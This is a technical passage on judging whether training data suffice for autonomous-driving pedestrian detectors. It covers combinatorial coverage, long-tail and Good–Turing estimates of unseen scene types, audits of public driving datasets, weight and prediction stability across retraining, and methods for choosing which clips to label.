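Because full combinations are so numerous, engineers usually settle for covering all pairs of values, such as heavy rain with severe damage. The six features form 15 pairs, which give 183 pairs of values: 48 where both features have four values, 108 where one has four and the other three, and 27 where both have three. Each image covers 15 of these value pairs. Between 16 and 25 well-chosen images can cover all 183 for one sign, so fewer than 1,100 can cover them for all 43 signs.

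In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) generalised this to groups of *k* conditions and called the result *k*-projection coverage. Twenty conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, a third of the correct number.) Experts can also weight the values. If night and rain each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images of rain at night.

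Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) give a small example in *nn-dependability-kit*, a free toolbox for checking driving networks. They describe motorway images by five categories: weather (cloudy, rainy or sunny), time (day or night), lane (inner or outer), curvature (straight, left or right) and surface (dry or wet). These categories allow 72 full combinations and 57 pairs of values from two different categories. The software calculates pair coverage by counting the pairs that appear in at least one image and dividing by 57.

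Six images from the A9 motorway near Munich cover only 8.3 percent of the 72 full combinations but 32 of the 57 pairs, or 56 percent. The software then suggests the most useful image to collect next, in this case a cloudy night in the inner lane on a dry right-hand bend, which would add seven pairs. Users can also exclude impossible cases such as sunshine at night, which removes one pair and 12 combinations.

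### A failure that needs three conditions

Suppose a detector fails only when it is night, the road is wet and the pedestrian wears dark clothes. A team tests it on four images:

| Time | Road | Clothing | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Bright | Yes |
| Day | Wet | Dark | Yes |
| Night | Dry | Dark | Yes |
| Night | Wet | Bright | Yes |

All 12 pairs of values appear, so pair coverage is 100 percent, and the detector passes every test. The team misses the failure because no image combines night, a wet road and dark clothes. Covering all triples would reveal it, but with three two-valued conditions, that requires images of all eight combinations.

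*Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US measurement institute NIST, describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Tests that cover every pair of conditions may still not include all four together.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions it usually takes to cause a failure. In the software failures that NIST studied between 1999 and 2004, it usually took one or two factors, and hardly ever more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive". For simulated driving, NIST cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which testing every combination of three factors found every type of fault, while random and search-based testing sometimes missed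 some.

There is good reason to doubt that the rule carries over to perception networks. In ordinary software, a faulty line of code tends to fail whenever its conditions are met, so one test per combination is enough. But a combination such as "night, wet road, dark clothes" describes millions of different images, and a network can get one right and the next wrong. The traffic-sign team would also save nothing, because with only six features, covering all six-way combinations means covering all 1,728 possible combinations.

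In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how many failures pair coverage misses in models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture and question in 400 combined ways, such as blurring the picture while misspelling the question. For two Qwen models, 26 to 29 percent of the questions that survived each change on its own failed under at least one combination. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of values found only 53 to 57 percent of the questions that failed this way, while testing the strongest changes first found 65 to 68 percent. A driving network may behave differently, but this is direct evidence that full pair coverage can leave many failures undetected in a neural network.

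### Conditions missing from the list

Every coverage figure depends on a written list of driving conditions. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka expect experts or authorities to propose the conditions and call such lists incomplete. Hawkins takes the conditions from a study of the operating environment and from known weaknesses of the method. Lists also leave out things that seem too trivial to write down. In her article for the University of York, Gauerhof gives the example of pedestrians wearing shorts, whom a detector may miss if too few appear in the training images.

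Data can have perfect coverage and still be useless for a particular case if the list of features omits the one that matters there. Suppose the traffic-sign team has an image for all 1,728 combinations, but every sign stands on the right side of the road. Adding "side of the road" to the list doubles the number of combinations to 3,456, and the coverage of the same images drops from 100 to 50 percent.

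De Gelder and colleagues' experiment has this weakness. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from HighD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They checked the scenarios for 18 tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle". Every tag appeared at least ten times in every category, which is full coverage for *n* = 10. But the tags described only the type, position and movement of vehicles, so the result would be the same if the drones had filmed only in sunny weather.

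They propose a second check, which measures how much of the recorded driving the categories describe. About a quarter of the moments in HighD fit none of the ten categories. The check is useful because it can expose a missing category that no expert has thought of. But adding one broad category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised coverage to 100 percent, even though such a category gives little information about what happens in those moments.

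Clustering also depends on a list, in this case of features. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that clusters of similar scenarios represent the full range only if the features used to form them are complete.

Another approach starts from a model of how the known conditions affect a sensor. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses statistical tests to flag relevant scenes in real laser-scanner data. Experts search these scenes for triggering conditions, meaning circumstances that set off a failure, then add any new ones to the model and test it again. This method can find new conditions only in recorded scenes.

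The safety standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them, as Bernhard (2024) explains in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*. Developers can fix a known hazardous scenario or exclude it from the design domain. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to handle because developers can't search the data for a condition they haven't listed. But statistical methods can estimate how often unseen kinds of scene will turn up.

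### The long tail and the next unseen scene

Driving has a long tail, meaning many kinds of situation that are each rare but together occur regularly. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual scene, and each makes up one in a million scenes. Together they account for 1 percent of driving. A team that records 100,000 scenes at random will see about 950 of these kinds, and the kinds it hasn't seen will still make up 0.90 percent of driving. With a million scenes, that share falls to 0.37 percent, so ten times as much recording removes only about 60 percent of the unseen share.

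A real team does not know how many kinds exist. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher, gets around this:

chance that the next scene is of an unseen type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of recorded scenes and *f*₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. This works because a scene's type is missing from the rest of the dataset only if that scene is the only example of its type. Checking each of the *n* scenes against all the others therefore finds a "new" type *f*₁ times.

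For example, if a team sorts 20,000 ten-second clips into types and finds 60 types that occur only once, the estimate is 60/20,000, or 0.3 percent. The car should meet a type missing from the data about once every 333 clips, or once in 55 minutes of driving. The estimate also works for the long tail above. Among 100,000 scenes, about 905 of the rare kinds would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be 0.905 percent, which matches the true unseen share.

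*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) explains that statisticians call the remainder, here 99.7 percent, the sample coverage. It is the share of future scenes whose type is already in the dataset. The coverage of a list of conditions differs because it gives rare and common conditions equal weight.

The estimate assumes that the recorded scenes are a random sample of those in operation. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states this assumption for training data in general. Clips from Phoenix can't be used to estimate how often snow scenes occur in Oslo. Counting frames instead of clips also makes the estimate unreliable. A strange vehicle that crosses the road once may appear in 30 frames, so its type no longer counts as seen once, and *f*₁ can fall to zero even when many types are missing from the dataset.

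The result also depends on how finely the team divides scenes into types. The estimate is zero if "driving" is the only type, and 100 percent if the description is so detailed that every scene is unique. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They first sorted the data by activity alone, which gave 14 types, then added the tilt of the sensor (44 types) and the intensity of movement (78 types). Each refinement raised the share of the data in poorly supported types. With a still finer division, about 95 percent lay in types with fewer than five examples. The true shares would probably be higher, because these were calculated from observed frequencies, which leave out types that never occurred.

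Finally, the estimate gives only the total chance of meeting something new, not which types are missing or whether any of them is dangerous. The estimate would be the same 0.3 percent whether the missing type was an oddly painted van or a person lying on the road. A type with one example also counts as seen, although the network may not have learned it.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask how long a team must record without finding a new type of scenario before it can stop. The chance of missing a type of frequency *p* in *n* independent scenes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To bring this down to 5 percent, *n* must be about 3/*p*. Their simulations gave matching results, with about 3,000 scenes needed for a type that makes up one in 1,000 and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. In a city example, they needed 46,000 scenes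 even to rule out an unseen type of one in 1,000, because their rule also requires every known type to appear, and some of those were as rare as one in 10,000.

This gives a sensible stopping rule for moderately rare scenario types, but not for the long tail of very rare ones. A team with 30,000 scenes and no recent surprises can be fairly sure that it has not missed a type that occurs in one scene in 10,000. Thousands of types that each occur in one scene in a million could still be missing, and together they might make up 1 percent of driving.

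### Coverage in the network's own feature space

Some researchers measure coverage with a trained network instead of a list of conditions. They feed every image through the network and record the values in one of its later layers, so each image becomes a point in a "feature space". Images with similar values lie close together. The researchers then divide the space into regions and count how many contain an image.

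The number of combinations is a problem here too, because dividing each of an image's 512 numbers into "high" and "low" already gives 2⁵¹² regions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that apply combinatorial testing to this problem. DeepCT keeps a table of combinations of neuron values and generates inputs for those not yet tested, although this can take a lot of computation for large networks. With two levels each, 512 neurons have 523,264 pairs of values. Another method splits the feature space into regions of equal density and selects test inputs that cover combinations of regions.

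If a team sets the boundaries so that every region holds the same number of its own images, that dataset has full coverage by construction, and the measure is useful only for comparing another dataset with it. The measure can also miss gaps. If the network has never learned to distinguish wheelchair users from cyclists, it may place both in the same region, and pictures of cyclists will make that region look well covered.

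There is little evidence that such measures predict errors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found that combinatorial coverage was correlated with test error on handwritten digits. This contradicted earlier work by Li and colleagues, who had seen no such correlation on natural inputs. Digits are also much simpler than street scenes. NIST, on a page updated in June 2026, says it is "far from clear" that neuron coverage has a significant relationship with safety in autonomous systems. A team can reasonably use feature-space coverage to look for unusual images, but high coverage is not a good reason to stop collecting data.

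### Audits of public driving datasets

Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023), in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, checked whether six well-known datasets contain objects at the distances that matter for braking. The datasets were KITTI, A2D2, Lyft Level 5, nuScenes, Waymo and ONCE. They calculated the distance a car needs to stop for a stationary obstacle on a dry road, at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and with no reaction time:

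| Speed | Braking distance | With half a second's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (city) | 14 m | 21 m |
| 100 km/h (country road) | 55 m | 69 m |
| 130 km/h (motorway) | 93 m | 111 m |

The last column adds a delay like the one in the earlier SMIRK calculation. Most of the datasets lacked labelled objects at the larger distances. One reason is that some labelling rules exclude objects below a certain size in pixels, and with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 93 metres away is only 18 pixels tall. Another is sensor range, which was 75 metres for Waymo's laser scanners. A detector trained on such data may work well in the city but have had almost no training examples at the distance where a car on the motorway must begin to brake.

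But distance is only a rough guide to danger. A pedestrian 14 metres ahead of a car is one second from being hit if the car is travelling at 50 km/h, but in no danger if it is parked. Diviš and colleagues worked with still images, which do not show relative speed, so they could not count the scenes with a short time to collision. Counting them requires the speeds and paths of the objects as well as their positions.

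The audit also found much repetition. In nuScenes, 9.55 percent of the material was static sequences, such as waiting at a crossroads. 99.8 percent of all objects were in the lower half of the picture, which is normal for a camera on a flat road but leaves few examples of the view from a car approaching a steep hill.

Weather is unevenly covered too. Bernhard reports that only 181 of the 100,000 images in BDD100K have the label "foggy". A team that set aside a fifth of them for testing would have about 36 images for measuring how well the detector works in fog. Some of the 13 percent of images without a weather label may also show fog. Fog is rare in most places, so the dataset may represent ordinary driving fairly well in this respect, but it gives a network few foggy images to learn from.

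Other gaps depend on the vehicle. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) compares existing datasets with what trucks and trams encounter in European cities. Most datasets come from passenger cars, whose cameras sit lower. They largely lack bridges and overhanging branches, which matter to a tall truck. Kroth and colleagues also found no large public dataset recorded from a city bus.

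They also examined how easily a team could fill such gaps on purpose. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, shows where to find cobblestones, narrow junctions, low bridges and tram crossings. Weather services help teams plan roughly for rain or fog, but few datasets record the exact weather. Such maps don't show roadworks or the behaviour of other road users, so a team can only keep driving until it meets them.

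## Whether stable weights show that the data suffice

Another possible stopping rule is based on the network's learned weights instead of its score. The data are considered sufficient once adding more no longer changes the weights appreciably. This rule requires neither a specification of the target function nor labelled test images, and it works for very simple models. In a deep network, however, the weights can change completely while the outputs stay the same, and stable outputs can still be wrong.

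### Three things that can settle

"The weights no longer change" can refer to three different observations:

1. The weights stop moving towards the end of one training run.
2. The weights come out nearly the same when the team adds, replaces or resamples training data and trains again. This is weight stability.
3. The outputs come out nearly the same after such a change of data, or after training again on the same data with another random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the images. This is functional stability.

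If the weights stop changing during a training run, that is not evidence that the network had enough data. The weights also settle when a network is trained on only ten images, and engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows changes in the weights regardless of the data. To find out whether the data suffice, the team has to train more than once and compare the results.

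### A model with one weight

The rule works well for a straight line through the origin, *y* = *w* · *x* plus noise. If the inputs have a mean square of 1 and the noise has variance σ², the least-squares estimate of *w* from *n* examples has variance σ²/*n*.

Suppose the team doubles its data. The variance of the change in the estimate is

σ²/*n* − σ²/(2*n*) = σ²/(2*n*)

This is also the variance of the new estimate around the true weight. In this model, stability therefore directly measures the estimation error, because the weight typically moves by about as much as the error that remains. With σ = 1, going from 5,000 to 10,000 examples typically shifts the weight by about 0.01 and leaves an error of about 0.01.

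The stability of the weights does not measure the approximation error. Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x*², the model is *y* = *wx*, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fitted weight *w* then settles at 0.75. The model gives 0.75 at *x* = 1, where the right answer is 1. At *x* = 2, where there are no training examples, it gives 1.5 instead of 4. More data from the same range only bring the weight closer to 0.75.

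### Different weights, same function

In a deep network, even the estimation error is hard to read from the weights. Take a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units, which pass on only positive values:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁ · relu(*w*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *a*₂ · relu(*w*₂*x* + *b*₂)

Each unit has an input weight *w*, a bias *b* and an output weight *a*. The table lists four settings and the distance of each from the original, using all six numbers as coordinates.

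| | Unit 1 (*w*, *b*, *a*) | Unit 2 (*w*, *b*, *a*) | *f*(2) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 2 | 1, −1, −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Units swapped | 1, −1, −3 | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 10, 0, 0.2 | 1, −1, −3 | 1 | 9.2 |
| Average of original and swapped | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | 3.6 |

Swapping the units only changes the order of the sum. Rescaling multiplies a unit's input by ten and divides its output by ten, so the two cancel. Both changes move the weights a long way but leave the network's output the same for every input. The average is closer to the original weights than the result of either change, but it computes a different function.

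Real networks have far more such duplicates. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ ways to reorder the units of ResNet-50 without changing its function. Rescaling adds infinitely many more.

Retraining a network rarely produces the same weights. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes an experiment in which two training runs were identical except for the last binary digit of one initial weight. The resulting networks differed about as much as networks trained with different random seeds.

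Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when this happens. They copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy slightly, and then trained both on the same images in the same order. Disturbing a single weight early in training was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, but the same disturbance later in training was not. Adding one image to a training set also disturbs early training, so the final weights can differ widely even if the team already has plenty of data.

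Pretrained networks cause the opposite problem. Kwok and colleagues found them orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random initial weights. If a team fine-tunes the same pretrained detector on two datasets, the final weights may be close largely because both runs started from the same weights.

### Lining up two networks

Weight matching tries to remove the differences that do not matter by reordering the units of one network so that its weights lie as close as possible to those of another. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so Ainsworth and colleagues improve the order of one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes. In the two-unit example, it would swap the units back and reduce the distance from 7.2 to zero.

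Distance is still a poor measure of how differently two networks behave, so researchers also test the weights in between. For two networks with weights *A* and *B* and loss *L*, the loss barrier is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of *L*(λ*A* + (1 − λ)*B*) − ½[*L*(*A*) + *L*(*B*)]

If the loss barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, meaning every weighted average of them works about as well as they do. Kwok and colleagues found that weight distance and loss barrier correlate in some settings but not in general.

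Ainsworth and colleagues measured no barrier between two wide ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10 after matching them. Matching reduced the barrier by 67 percent on ImageNet, and it did not work for narrow networks. Width may explain much of the success. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the networks is enough to make their average perform as well as the originals, without reordering.

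Transformers, the architecture of many recent image and language networks, have further symmetries. Inside each attention head, for example, one matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if another is multiplied by its inverse. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, took more of these symmetries into account and found the first low-barrier paths between independently trained vision transformers. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the approach and compared methods on ImageNet:

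| Loss barrier between two vision transformers | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 6.58 | 6.57 | 6.47 |
| Weight matching | 6.58 | 6.50 | 6.48 |
| Learned matching (Theus and colleagues) | 2.18 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| Learned matching of both networks (Li and Shen) | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9, so without matching, the average of two good networks is roughly as bad as guessing. Weight matching hardly helps. Learned matching helps a great deal, but it uses gradient descent to find the symmetries that make the averages work best, so it needs training data and much more computation. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some simple multi-layer networks the barrier can grow without limit, even after reordering units in the first two layers.

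Even a perfect match would not show that the data suffice. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two parts with very different mixes of classes and trained one network on each. After matching, averaging the two networks' weights gave a lower test loss than either network had, so there was no barrier at the midpoint. But a network trained on all the data did better still, which means that each of the two would have gained from more data despite the absence of a barrier.

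### Replacing one training example

Learning theory has a stability criterion that does not depend on how the weights are arranged. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) derived error bounds from how much a learning algorithm's result depends on individual training examples. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) applied the idea to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one example or a small batch at a time.

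They call a training procedure ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most ε. The average gap between training loss and loss on new examples is then also at most ε. The proof is short:

1. Pick one training example and note the trained network's loss on it.
2. Replace that example with a fresh one from the same distribution and train again. The loss on the original example changes by at most ε.
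3. The retrained network has never seen the original example, so its loss there is, on average, its loss on new data.

The theorem limits the gap between the two losses but not the losses themselves. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is stable, with ε = 0, and its training error matches its true error, but both are high. Stability can also come from the training method instead of the data. If training penalises large weights with strength λ, ε is at most a constant divided by λ*n*, according to *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability*, a textbook chapter. Raising λ tenfold therefore cuts this bound to a tenth without adding any images.

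Hardt and colleagues proved three bounds for stochastic gradient descent. In the table, *L* limits how steep the loss is, β limits how quickly its slope changes, and *T* is the number of steps.

| Loss as a function of the weights | Step size | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (one valley) | At most 2/β | (2*L*²/*n*) · sum of the step sizes |
| Strongly convex (curvature at least γ) | Constant, at most 1/β | 2*L*²/(γ*n*) |
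| Non-convex, between 0 and 1 | Never rising, at most *c*/*t* at step *t* | About *T*^(β*c*/(β*c* + 1)) / *n* |

The convex bound shrinks as the dataset grows only if the step size also falls. Ten passes with a constant step size α take 10*n* steps, so the bound is 20α*L*² for any *n*.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the bound depends heavily on β*c*. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for 100,000 examples and a million steps is about 0.01 if β*c* is 1 and about 2.5 if β*c* is 9. A bound of 2.5 is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. The proof also requires a loss without kinks, which rules out ReLU units, and step sizes that shrink much faster than most engineers would choose.

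Later work has relaxed some conditions, mostly for convex losses. Many teams train with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might harm generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved that for smooth convex losses it weakens the stability bound by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − *m*)^1.5, where *m* is the momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9, that factor is about 32. Their result does not cover a pedestrian detector, because its loss is non-convex.

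In driving video, a single frame has many near-copies, so a team that tests stability this way should replace whole clips.

### Equal scores, different outputs

Detector scores usually change little between training runs. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, using three random seeds for each. The standard deviation of each detector's average precision across seeds was only 0.06 to 0.15 points. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports a score of 51.46 ± 0.82 over five runs of one detector on the street scenes of Cityscapes.

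But averaging the outputs of those five Cityscapes networks raised the score to 54.29. If all five had computed the same function, averaging their outputs would not have changed the score.

Networks with such differences can still have similar scores because they can make the same number of mistakes on different people. Suppose two detectors each miss 200 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 80 of those are the same people. Both have a miss rate of 2 percent, yet they disagree about 240 pedestrians. Prediction churn is the share of predictions that differ between two trained models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found substantial churn between ResNets trained repeatedly on the same images, even among images they classified correctly.

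D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence that models with equal scores can differ in important ways, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, then ran stress tests that included artificially damaged images and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

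| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on pixelated ones. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary test images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images. Pairs of larger networks, pretrained on 300 million images, disagreed less, but still more often on ObjectNet images (25 percent) than on ordinary ones (6 percent).

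D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect with a change of camera, which matters for carmakers that switch camera suppliers. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

Retrained networks can disagree even when no data are missing. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues that networks vary on a finite test set mainly because they are well calibrated as a group. Suppose 70 percent of retrained networks label certain blurry figures as pedestrians, and 70 percent of those figures really are pedestrians. The group is then well calibrated, although individual networks disagree, and performance over the whole distribution can be nearly constant. D'Amour and colleagues' results fit this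 for ordinary ImageNet images, where the differences in score looked like chance, but on ObjectNet some networks were consistently better than others. Zero churn is therefore an unreasonable target, but high churn in one condition is worth investigating.

These experiments changed only the seed, whereas Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) changed the training data in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. For each of nine chemistry datasets, they drew ten training sets of the original size at random, allowing repeats, so that any two shared about 40 percent of the original examples. They trained a small network on each set and compared all 45 pairs of networks. Depending on the dataset, accuracy differed by an average of only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points within a pair, but the predicted class differed for 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the test molecules.

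Averaging five networks trained on different samples of the data cut this churn by 40 to 54 percent, but averaging five trained on the same sample with different seeds did not reliably reduce it. So a team that varies only the seed can miss much of the instability that comes from the data. The percentages may not carry over to driving, because these training sets had at most 4,658 examples and the data were very different from street images.

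More data did not reliably remove the churn either. On one dataset, the difference between the networks' predicted probabilities shrank roughly as the training set size to the power of −0.2, so halving the difference takes about 32 times as much data.

### Stable by day, wrong at night

The main objection to the stability criterion is that a network's weights can become stable even when it has learned the wrong function. A detector with a single weight *w* can show this. Its input *x* is the contrast between an object and the road behind it, which is positive if the object is brighter. The detector reports a pedestrian if *w* · *x* is positive.

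In this made-up example, pedestrians by day look darker than the road, with an average contrast of −1, and other objects look brighter, with an average of +1. At night, headlights reverse the two averages. The contrast has a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and half of the objects are pedestrians. Least squares fits the weight to labels of +1 for a pedestrian and −1 for anything else.

| Training images | *w* settles at | Pedestrians found by day | Pedestrians found at night |
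|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | −0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 90% day, 10% night | −0.4 | 84% | 16% |
| 50% day, 50% night | 0 | 84% or 16%, by chance | The reverse |

When the detector is trained only on daytime images, the weight's standard error falls from 0.035 after 100 images to 0.0035 after 10,000. The data are soon sufficient by any stability criterion, but the detector still misses 84 percent of pedestrians at night.

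Adding a few night images changes the weight by a fifth but changes no decisions, because only the sign of *w* matters. With equal numbers of day and night images, the weight is typically within about a thousandth of zero after a million images. It can be positive or negative, so retraining on a new sample can reverse every decision. No amount of data fixes this, because one weight cannot express both rules. The detector needs a second input that indicates whether it is dark.

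Measuring outputs instead of weights would not have exposed the day-only detector, because every retrained copy makes the same mistake and churn at night is therefore zero. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, in which all models share a defect that comes from the data, from underspecification, in which the models diverge. If retrained networks disagree in some condition, that is good evidence that the training data leave the behaviour there unsettled, but their agreement is not evidence that the behaviour is right. Real detectors probably fall between these two kinds of failure, since daytime training does help somewhat at night, as it did for Hashemi and colleagues' day-only detector.

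Stable outputs therefore justify only the narrow conclusion that, with the same network and training procedure, more data from the same source would change the outputs little. They do not show that the data cover night scenes, that the labels are right, or that the network is large enough. Stable weights do not justify even the narrow conclusion, except in models as simple as the straight line. A plateau in the learning curve has much the same limits, but it is at least based on comparing the network's outputs with correct answers.

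### Measuring output change for each scenario class

A team can still use functional stability to decide where more data would help, as long as it measures each scenario class separately and also checks the error rate. One workable procedure combines D'Amour and colleagues' repeated training with Prastalo and Jablonka's changes of data:

1. Divide the validation clips into classes such as day, night and wheelchair users.
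2. Train three or more networks on the current data with different seeds, and the same number on the enlarged data. To test stability before collecting anything, use 80 percent of the existing training clips as the "current" data and all of them as the "enlarged" data.
3. For each pair of networks, count the pedestrians that one finds and the other misses at the confidence cut-off the car will use. Count false detections that only one of them makes separately.
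4. In each class, compare the disagreement between networks trained on the same data with the disagreement between networks trained on different data. Only the excess reflects the new data.
5. Read the result alongside the miss rate of the networks trained on the enlarged data.

The following figures are invented to show how a team might interpret the results.

| Class | Missed | Disagreement, same data | Disagreement, current and enlarged data | Interpretation |
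|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 0.8% | 0.9% | More of these images would do little |
| Night | 12% | 6% | 11% | The new data still change the network |
| Wheelchair users | 40% | 1% | 1% | Stable and wrong |

If 90 percent of the pedestrians appear by day, 9.9 percent appear at night and 0.1 percent use wheelchairs, the average disagreement between current and enlarged data is only 1.9 percent, and this average hides both problems. For wheelchair users, the team should first check whether the new batch contained any. If it did not, the low figure does not show whether more examples would help. If it did, wrong labels or a network that is too small become more likely explanations.

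The test set needs enough examples of each small class. Measuring a disagreement of 1 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 pedestrians from separate clips. Steps 3 and 4 can also use unlabelled footage, by comparing the networks' boxes with each other, but measuring the miss rate requires labels.

Training six or more networks is expensive, but even one extra run gives useful information. When Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test molecules by how much their predictions changed after one retraining, the top 30 percent contained 58 to 100 percent of the class changes. A driving team could rank its clips the same way and have people look first at those where the original and retrained detectors disagree most.

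## Choosing which examples to collect and label

Ranking clips by how much two detectors disagree is one way to decide what people should label next. There are many other ways, and some do worse than picking at random. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a planning network. To match the score from 1,000 randomly chosen clips, one method needed 8,000 clips and another needed 180.

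They state the problem formally. A team has a training set *D*, a pool *P* of further clips and a budget of *B* clips. It looks for the selection *S* that gives the best score *U* after retraining:

maximise *U*(*D* ∪ *S*) over all *S* in *P* with exactly *B* clips

There are about 10⁶³² ways to choose 250 clips from the pool of 31,539, and measuring the value of one choice takes a full training run. Practical methods therefore use a score that takes less computation. Even *U* is only a proxy for closeness to the target function, because it measures agreement with a validation set's labels. If that set contains no wheelchair users, a method that finds them does not score higher for doing so.

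In active learning, a team trains a network, uses it to score the unlabelled pool, labels the images with the best scores, and repeats. Data pruning starts with a labelled dataset and discards part of it, which usually saves computing but not labelling.

### Six ways to score one image

Suppose an image shows a wheelchair user crossing the road at night, 20 metres ahead, and the detector gives a confidence *p* of 0.2 that a pedestrian is there.

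Model uncertainty is usually measured as the entropy of the output, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the network's confidence that the image is a positive example. The entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the network is certain. A positive image with a confidence of 0.2 scores 0.72. With a confidence of 0.01, it would score only 0.08, although the mistake would be worse.

Diversity depends on how much an image differs from those already labelled. Core-set selection is meant to leave no image in the pool far from a labelled one in a network's feature space. The usual procedure picks the image farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, adds it to the labelled set, and recalculates the distances before picking the next. If the wheelchair image is 3.0 from its nearest labelled neighbour and a typical image is 0.5 from its own, the procedure picks the wheelchair image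 early.

Difficulty measures how wrong the network is, so it requires the label. One version, the EL2N score, is the length of the error vector (the outputs minus the correct values), averaged over about ten briefly trained networks (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, *Beyond neural scaling laws*, 2022). The outputs here are 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.8 for "nobody", and the correct values are 1 and 0, so the length for this one network is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.13 out of a possible 1.41.

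Influence is the effect of training on this image on the loss elsewhere. The direct way to measure it is to train with and without the image, which is expensive. A cheaper estimate follows from the gradient descent formula. One step of size η on image *x* changes the loss on test image *z* by about

−η · (*g*ₓ · *g*_z)

where *g*ₓ and *g*_z list the slopes of the two losses for every weight. If the product of the lists is positive, training on *x* helps with *z*. The slopes for *x* depend on its label, so BADGE, a common active-learning method, uses the network's own prediction in place of the label.

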